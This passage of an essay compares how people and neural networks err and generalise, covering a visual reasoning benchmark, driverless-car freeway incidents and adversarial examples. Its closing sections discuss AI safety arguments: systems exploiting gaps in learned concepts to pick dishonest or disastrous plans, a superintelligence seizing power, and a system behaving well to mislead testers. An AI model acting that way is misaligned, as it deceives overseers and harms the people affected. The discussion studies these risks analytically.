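The 100% score doesn't establish the opposite conclusion either, because developers may have trained their models on many similar games. Geirhos and colleagues' networks similarly mastered whichever noise they were trained on. A person who masters a new game in minutes could end with the same score as a model that needs months of further development. So the rapid improvement removes a piece of evidence for the extension claim but is not good evidence against it. A model's first score on a new kind of game, before its developers have had time to respond,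 would be more informative, and in March 2026 that score was close to zero.

### Easy questions asked many times

Models can also fail on questions that need no special knowledge or new rules. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) collects 544 such questions. In one, the model is given a picture of coffee mugs and must count those in front that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four that require the same skill but differ in details such as names, layout or the order of clauses.

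The researchers tested 18 models on every question six times. The best five gave the right answer on 96% to 98% of single tries. A stricter score counts a group of four questions only if a model answers each one correctly on four tries, for 16 correct answers in total. On this score, the same five models averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%.

Part of this drop is simple arithmetic. If a model had a 97% chance of being right each time, and its mistakes were unrelated, it would get 16 answers in a row right

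0.97¹⁶ ≈ 61%

of the time. The real figure is higher because a model's errors cluster on particular questions, and so leave other groups untouched.

People took the test under a different rule. Four people answered one of the four questions in each group, once each, and were right 90.8% of the time. If a person were right 90.8% of the time and made unrelated slips, they would get 16 in a row right only 21% of the time. This figure is only an illustration, because people's slips may cluster and they would remember their earlier answers. But it shows that 85.8% is not evidence that the best models are less reliable than people. On single tries, the best models did better than people.

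They did so even though the researchers had chosen the questions to be hard for models and easy for people. At least one of a panel of earlier models had got each question wrong, and the researchers kept a group of questions only if at least three of the four people had solved its first question. Before that selection, people were right 80.3% of the time. Choosing questions this way is a mild form of attack, although 16 of the 18 models came out after the researchers had finished collecting the questions.

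People and models differed more clearly in the kinds of question they got wrong than in overall accuracy. People did worst on mathematical and rule-following questions (76%) and best on visual ones (84%), while the models did best on mathematical and rule-following questions (98%) and worst on visual ones (83%). Across 19 narrower categories, the rank correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. For example, people did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, but were good at counting objects, which the models often got wrong. People had answered a larger set of questions than the 18 models, so only the order of the categories is comparable. But five earlier models showed the same order on the full set. This is good evidence that people and models tend to get different kinds of question wrong.

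Another AI model attributed about 73% of the models' wrong answers to misreading a picture, mostly by misjudging a position or direction or by miscounting. A second model gave almost the same share. More time to reason helped little with pictures. When Google's Gemini 4 Carbon could reason for longer, its strict score rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual ones. Much of the remaining gap between current models and people on easy questions therefore seems to come from how the models perceive pictures rather than how they reason about them.

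The rule-following questions include reordering strings and manipulating symbols regardless of their usual meaning. These tasks are related to the altered-alphabet test but not identical to it. The nine best models scored between 83.3% and 98.3% on this group of questions under the strict rule, which suggests that the difficulties Lewis and Mitchell found have shrunk a great deal.

Models still sometimes solve the familiar version of a puzzle and miss a changed detail, or accept a false premise. These mistakes made up 8% of wrong answers. People made them too. When a question asked about an event that never happened, three of the four people named a real treaty. Answering from habit is therefore a sign of a way of thinking peculiar to machines only if models do it much more often than people on the same questions.

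Within each group, a model that failed one question was only slightly more likely to fail the others, though all four were supposed to require the same skill. Models from different companies also tended to fail the same question. In one group about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question and rarely failed the other three. *Humanity's First Exam* describes the changes between questions as minor, but something in that question evidently made most of the models fail. Because people answered only one question per group, nobody knows whether they would have found that question harder too.

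### Driverless cars

Driving also produces unfamiliar situations, where mistakes can injure people. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a section closed for construction and one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo says nobody was hurt and no car collided with anything. The company then paused driverless freeway rides across the United States, for the second time that year, but kept its cars running on city streets.

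Few human drivers would try to pass a line of patrol cars blocking the road. Yet in Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers (*Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, Fortune, 2026).

The two facts are compatible. Suppose that human drivers have 100 injury crashes and driverless cars have 18 over the same distance. Even if no person would have caused any of those 18, the driverless cars would still injure far fewer people. So we can't infer from a low crash rate that the cars make the same mistakes as people, or from a bizarre mistake that they are more dangerous overall.

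The closure alone is also weak evidence for the error claim. People sometimes drive into roadworks too, and the crash figures don't show how often human or automated drivers do so. Driving into roadworks without injuring anyone doesn't count as an injury crash, and the closure came after the period Waymo analysed.

Unfamiliar mistakes also matter because cars that run the same software can share a weakness. If one human driver misreads a closure, the next may well notice the signs. Several Waymo cars made the error at the same closure, and the company had to stop a whole type of service while it looked for a fix.

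## What a difference in errors can show about generalisation

When a self-driving car drives into a closed road, the mistake alone doesn't show what its software failed to learn. The software may have no concept of a road closure, or it may have the concept but too poor a view of the cones to apply it. Every comparison of human and machine errors raises this problem, and psychologists faced it long before there were neural networks to compare with people.

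### Knowing something and showing it

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, takes a distinction from linguistics between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does when tested. A native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" has slipped but knows the past tense of "swim", whereas an English speaker who can't follow a sentence in Mandarin doesn't know the language.

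Babies drop their toys, probably because their hands are clumsy rather than because they don't know that things fall. When psychologists show them an object floating in the air, they stare at it longer than at one resting on a surface, as if surprised. In other cases, a fairer test confirms an apparent difference in ability. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers don't start to speak, which might only mean that they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore taught sign language to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky, who learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar.

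Firestone wants comparisons with machines to meet the same standard. An experimenter can give a network human limits, as Elsayed and colleagues did by imitating the eye, or give people a network's limits, such as a fixed list of labels. He also points out that some adversarial changes are too small for an ordinary screen to display. The altered picture on the screen is then physically identical to the original, so a person's failure to see a difference shows nothing about how people classify pictures.

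An experiment on sound shows how much the choice of test can matter. Earlier researchers had garbled spoken commands by removing features of the audio that a speech-recognition program doesn't use. The program still recognised the commands, but no listeners could write them down. Lepori and Firestone (2020), in *Can you hear me now?*, made new clips by the same method and gave people easier tasks with two possible answers each, so guessing would score 50%.

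| Task | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Pick the clip with English in it, out of a garbled phrase and the same clip played backwards | 70.6% |
| Say whether a single clip contains English | 62.2% |
| Choose the missing last word of a familiar phrase | 67.6% |
| Same task, counting only clips played once, before the options appeared | 69.8% |
| Choose the answer to a spoken sum | 64.6% |

The sums are the hardest result to dismiss, because mishearing one word usually makes the answer wrong. Someone who heard only "minus" might still do well by picking the smaller number, but people were right 67.8% of the time on the trials where that kind of guess is wrong.

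So people understood more than their failure to write anything down had suggested, though still a minority of what they heard. If a person either solves a sum or guesses, a score of 64.6% means solving about 29% of the sums, since 0.29 + 0.71 × ½ ≈ 0.65. The program was also not a neural network, and it was right about the clips because they contained English, whereas GoogLeNet's "gibbon" label was wrong. The experiment is good evidence that a demanding test can underestimate people, but it is not evidence that people could find the gibbon if they were given a better test.

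### Checks for a fair comparison

Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, turn such worries into a checklist:

1. Isolate the property in question, because people and networks differ in many ways at once.
2. Test both under conditions as similar as possible, and state the differences that remain.
3. Ask whether a mechanism is necessary for the task or only one way of doing it.
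4. Find out whether the result holds for other tasks and other data.
5. Watch for human bias in the design of the test and in the reading of its results.

They illustrate the last point with a network they trained to tell whether a picture contained a closed outline among loose lines. It was right 99.95% of the time, compared with 88% for people. People are thought to do this by joining up the pieces of the line, but the network may have used another method. Its accuracy fell almost to chance when the researchers changed the width or colour of the lines, while people did as well with white lines as with black ones. A second network could use only patches of 33 by 33 pixels, too small to take in the whole outline, and it still reached almost 90%, so the task could evidently be solved in most cases without joining up the whole outline.

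The second check overturned a published difference between people and computer vision programs. Ullman and colleagues cropped photographs until people could only just recognise the object, then cropped slightly further. The share of people who recognised it dropped by 0.71 on average, compared with a drop of 0.14 for the programs. They concluded that human vision uses features and processes that the programs lack. But they had chosen the crops by testing people. When Funke and colleagues let a network choose its own crops in a similar way, its confidence in the right answer dropped by 0.99.

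The two drops aren't on quite the same scale, since one is a share of people and the other is a single network's confidence. Still, the network was plainly sensitive to small losses of detail. The remaining difference is that people and the network needed different crops, which supports the claim about features but leaves no support for a larger claim about how recognition works.

Firestone's own example of a difference that survives fair testing did not hold up for long. Kim, Ricci and Serre (2018) trained nine convolutional networks on puzzles about simple shapes. The networks learned to tell whether one shape was inside another, but performed at or near chance at telling whether two shapes were the same, which people find trivial. Firestone judged the difference to be deep because neither poor visual acuity nor a restricted list of answers could explain the failure.

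Those networks had at most six layers. Funke and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, already pretrained on ImageNet, on 28,000 examples of each puzzle, and it reached high accuracy on all of them, including the same-or-different ones. With only 1,000 examples, it did worse on the same-or-different puzzles than on the others. They point out that this gap doesn't show a weakness specific to networks, because people have a lifetime of visual experience, and a human visual system that started from nothing might find the same puzzles hard. A difference between people and the networks tested can therefore pass every check and still not hold for other networks.

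Human performance needs as much scrutiny as machine performance. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, Buckner warns of "anthropofabulation", his word for measuring other minds against an inflated idea of what people can do. *Humanity's First Exam* avoids this by testing people on the same kinds of questions as the models.

### When the behaviour matches

Similar behaviour can also be misleading evidence of a shared mechanism. Many researchers call deep networks the best models of biological vision, because they classify photographs more accurately than other models and best predict people's errors and brain activity. Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision*, reply that good predictions don't establish that the networks work like biological vision. The usual benchmarks record how people or neurons respond to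 pictures in which many features vary together, so a model can predict the responses from a different feature than the one people or neurons respond to.

For instance, the network that sorted stars and moons by position would score very high on a benchmark of pictures arranged like its training set, because its answers there would nearly match those of a person who sorts by shape.

Wichmann and Geirhos make a related distinction between a statistical model, which only has to produce the right outputs, and a mechanistic one, whose parts are meant to correspond to the causes of behaviour. For now they count networks as statistical models at best. They also object to ranking models on a single scale, because a model may predict well but explain little. Benchmarks can also give a low score to a system that does work like a human. Firestone remarks that a small child, despite having a human brain,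 would almost certainly get a low score for behaviour on Brain-Score, a well-known benchmark of this kind.

*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published the article by Bowers and colleagues with replies from other researchers. In one reply, Schrimpf, a creator of Brain-Score, and his co-authors complain that Bowers and colleagues dispute the leading models without producing better ones and avoid the public benchmarks on which anyone could compare models. Op de Beeck and Bracci (2023) defend neural networks as a general framework for modelling the mind, one that can cover human cognition as a whole as well as single psychological effects.

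Summerfield and Thompson (2023), in *Thinking beyond the ventral stream*, agree with critics that networks often fail to capture what earlier research found about perception. They would keep the networks but change the tasks, so that models have to understand scenes and prepare actions, as animals do. Linsley and Serre (2023), in *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data*, report that networks' strategies are becoming less like people's as the networks become larger and more accurate. The evidence from distorted pictures is more mixed. Maniquet and colleagues found that larger networks resembled people more closely in which distortions were hard for them, but not always in which categories they confused.

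Golan, Taylor and colleagues (2023) reply in *Deep neural networks are not a single hypothesis* that networks are a language in which researchers can state many different ideas about how the mind computes. If they are right, an error by one network is evidence against its particular combination of design, data and training, and the claim that "networks" generalise differently from people is too broad to test. By the same reasoning, a good score for one network does not support networks in general.

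In their response, *Clarifying status of DNNs as models of human vision* (2023), Bowers and colleagues deny wanting to abandon networks, and say everyone agrees that networks will play an important role. They hold that researchers should build models to explain vision rather than to predict responses, and they reject the demand that any serious model must work directly from images. So the two sides disagree mainly about what a model is for. Their narrower point about inference seems to me hard to answer, because a benchmark that never separates two features can't show which one a model uses.

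### Why the search is one-sided

An attacker gets a network's whole gradient from one backward pass. To measure a person's gradient, an experimenter would have to change each of the picture's 150,528 colour values in turn and see how the person's answers shifted. Detecting a shift of even two percentage points takes about 2,500 choices, so one gradient for one picture would take

150,528 × 2,500 ≈ 376 million choices,

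or almost 12 years at one choice per second, day and night. Even that is far too few, because changing a single colour value would shift the answers by much less than two points.

This affects how much we can learn from the lack of known adversarial examples for people. Suppose that someone thinks it equally likely that people do and don't have such examples within a given budget, and that the experiments so far had a 5% chance of finding them if they exist. When the experiments find nothing, the probability that they exist falls from 50% to

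0.5 × 0.95 / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5) ≈ 49%.

A search with a 90% chance of success would have brought it down to 9%. A successful attack on a network requires no such calculation, because it proves that the adversarial example exists.

Nobody knows how likely an experiment is to expose such a weakness in human vision if one exists, but the chance may be low when the experimenter has to use changes designed to fool a network. Nakkiran's examples fooled the network he attacked almost every time, but they fooled a separately trained one less than 2% of the time. If human vision has weaknesses that are just as specific, images made to fool a network are unlikely to expose them. A lifetime of reliable vision doesn't rule out such weaknesses, because networks are also reliable when the only changes to their images are random noise.

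Comparisons between people and networks are fairer when nobody has searched for the weaknesses of either, as with blurred pictures and newly taken photographs. Adversarial changes can also meet this condition if they were made to fool a different network from the one being tested. Veerabadran and colleagues used such changes in their pair-choice experiments and still found a large difference between people and the test network.

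Experimenters can search more effectively for images that fool people if they use a better stand-in for human vision. Images made with the robust networks of Gaziv and colleagues changed far more human answers than images made with ordinary networks. Experimenters could also refit the stand-in to people's answers after each session, as Guo and colleagues did with recordings from a monkey. Or they could weaken the attack on the network being tested by hiding its gradient and allowing the attacker only as many answers as a person could give in a few sessions. If the network were still much easier to fool than people, the attacker's access to the gradient could not explain the difference.

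### From misread pictures to human values

Some writers on AI safety draw a much broader conclusion from these errors, which is that good behaviour on familiar cases doesn't show that a system has learned the concept we had in mind. A classifier can be right about nearly every ordinary photograph of a bird and still have learned a category that includes many obvious non-birds and leaves out many obvious birds. Likewise, an AI system that learned what "honest" or "good for people" means from examples might agree with us in every case we check and disagree elsewhere. On this view, the altered panda is an early and harmless instance of a general problem.

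The worry is greatest when a system searches for whatever its learned concept rates most highly. Suppose that a system scores possible actions by how good they are, and that for one action in a million the score is badly wrong, so that a disastrous action outscores every good one. If the system rates a single ordinary suggestion, the chance of such an error is one in a million. If it compares ten million actions and carries out the one with the highest score, the chance that at least one of them is a disaster with a top score is

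1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000,000 ≈ 99.995%,

and the system will then choose a disaster. The score is equally accurate in both cases. The difference is that a search for high scores also finds the undeserved ones, which is exactly what an attack on an image classifier does on purpose.

Adversarial training is harder to apply to plans than to pictures. It needs a size limit below which changes don't alter the right label, and even a small change can turn a good plan into a terrible one. People could judge each unusual plan, but that is slow, and a plan that misleads the system into giving it a high score may mislead the judges too.

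More hopeful writers point out that image generators draw faces with nostrils, although no programmer told them that faces have nostrils. This makes it less likely that a learned concept will leave out something obvious. But generators produce typical examples of their training data, and the argument is about extreme cases.

A model's errors on images also don't necessarily extend to its values. If a model miscounts coffee mugs because of how it processes an image, its concept of honesty, learned largely from text, may be unaffected. Such errors show that accurate classifiers can have strange boundaries, but they don't show how strange the boundaries of other concepts are.

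### Carlsmith's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares defend a strong version of the pessimistic argument in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They expect current methods to produce AI systems with a messy mix of strange drives that happened to lead to high ratings in training. They think a superintelligent system of that kind would take over the world and remake it into something people would find worthless.

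Carlsmith (2025), in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, finds it plausible that the drives will be strange. He wrote the essay shortly before starting a job at Anthropic, and speaks only for himself in it. His objection is that strange isn't the same as unsafe. Image classifiers are open to attacks that wouldn't fool people, so they recognise cats in a somewhat alien way, yet they can be reliable enough for real use, even on pictures unlike their training data. He compares two tasks:

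- Given a set of pictures, find the ones with a cat in them and choose one.
- Given a set of possible actions, find the ones that fit a common-sense reading of some instructions and choose one.

If a network can learn the first well enough from limited but accurate examples, he sees no obvious reason the second should differ in kind.

He imagines an AI system that cares about "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some other cases. Such a system might still behave honestly wherever it matters. Any two people also have slightly different ideas of honesty, and we don't conclude from this that one of them will lie to us in the next unusual situation.

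Carlsmith accepts that the point about search applies to a system that tries to bring about the best possible future according to its own values. He suggests that recognising an unfamiliar cat takes a less exact concept than creating the most cat-like image possible. He therefore wants AI systems to use concepts such as honesty as filters, much as an honest person rules out dishonest actions and then chooses among the rest on other grounds, rather than looking for the most honest action available. He also argues that the most "schmonest" action, however odd, needn't involve seizing power, whereas almost any ambitious long-term goal gives a system some reason to seize it.

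How well the comparison with cats holds depends heavily on the network, and Carlsmith says he is no expert on the evidence. Many networks trained on ImageNet failed to recognise household objects in odd positions, but some later ones with far broader training did much better. So the comparison works best for systems whose training covered almost everything, and when nobody is looking for their mistakes. Theory can't settle how well it works in other cases because, according to Ilievski and colleagues, the main mathematical theories of generalisation assume that new data resemble the training data, and offer no general guarantees when they don't.

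Filters are also more vulnerable to search than they first appear. Suppose a system looks for the most profitable of ten million plans that pass its honesty test, the test wrongly passes one plan in a million, and the dishonest plans make the most money. The system will very probably choose one of the ten or so dishonest plans that slipped through, even though it was only trying to maximise profit. Carlsmith calls this the "nearest unblocked neighbor" problem and counts it among the biggest obstacles to his approach. He adds that it would arise even if the system's ethical concepts were entirely human, and that it shrinks if people restrict what the system can do. Both points seem right to me, but a concept with strange boundaries probably has more gaps than a human one, and people will find those gaps harder to foresee.

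Yudkowsky and Soares answer that today's systems only occasionally meet situations radically unlike their training, while a superintelligent one would meet them constantly because it would have many more options. Carlsmith thinks this is possible but avoidable. Developers could make a system more capable only in settings where it has no chance to do serious harm, then train and test it at its new level of capability before relying on it. They could also keep training it on a sample of its real work, so the work never drifts far from the training data.

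Ilievski and colleagues take a position close to Carlsmith's on people and AI systems that work together. They say it is enough for the *result* of a system's generalisation to match human concepts, even if the process doesn't. But they also require that people can assess the system's answers, which is harder when people can't predict where the system will go wrong.

Despite his more reassuring argument, Carlsmith calls it extremely dangerous to depend on systems that are smarter than people and have alien drives, and he wants early AI systems to help find a better way of building later ones. He also complains that pessimists count every bizarre failure as evidence and ignore the many unfamiliar cases that systems handle well. Experiments could address part of the dispute, and he proposes training a system to follow instructions in one kind of situation and testing it in others. The results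 are informative only if the system isn't behaving well to mislead the testers. Nobody has to worry about that with image classifiers, so the comparison with cats is least reassuring here.
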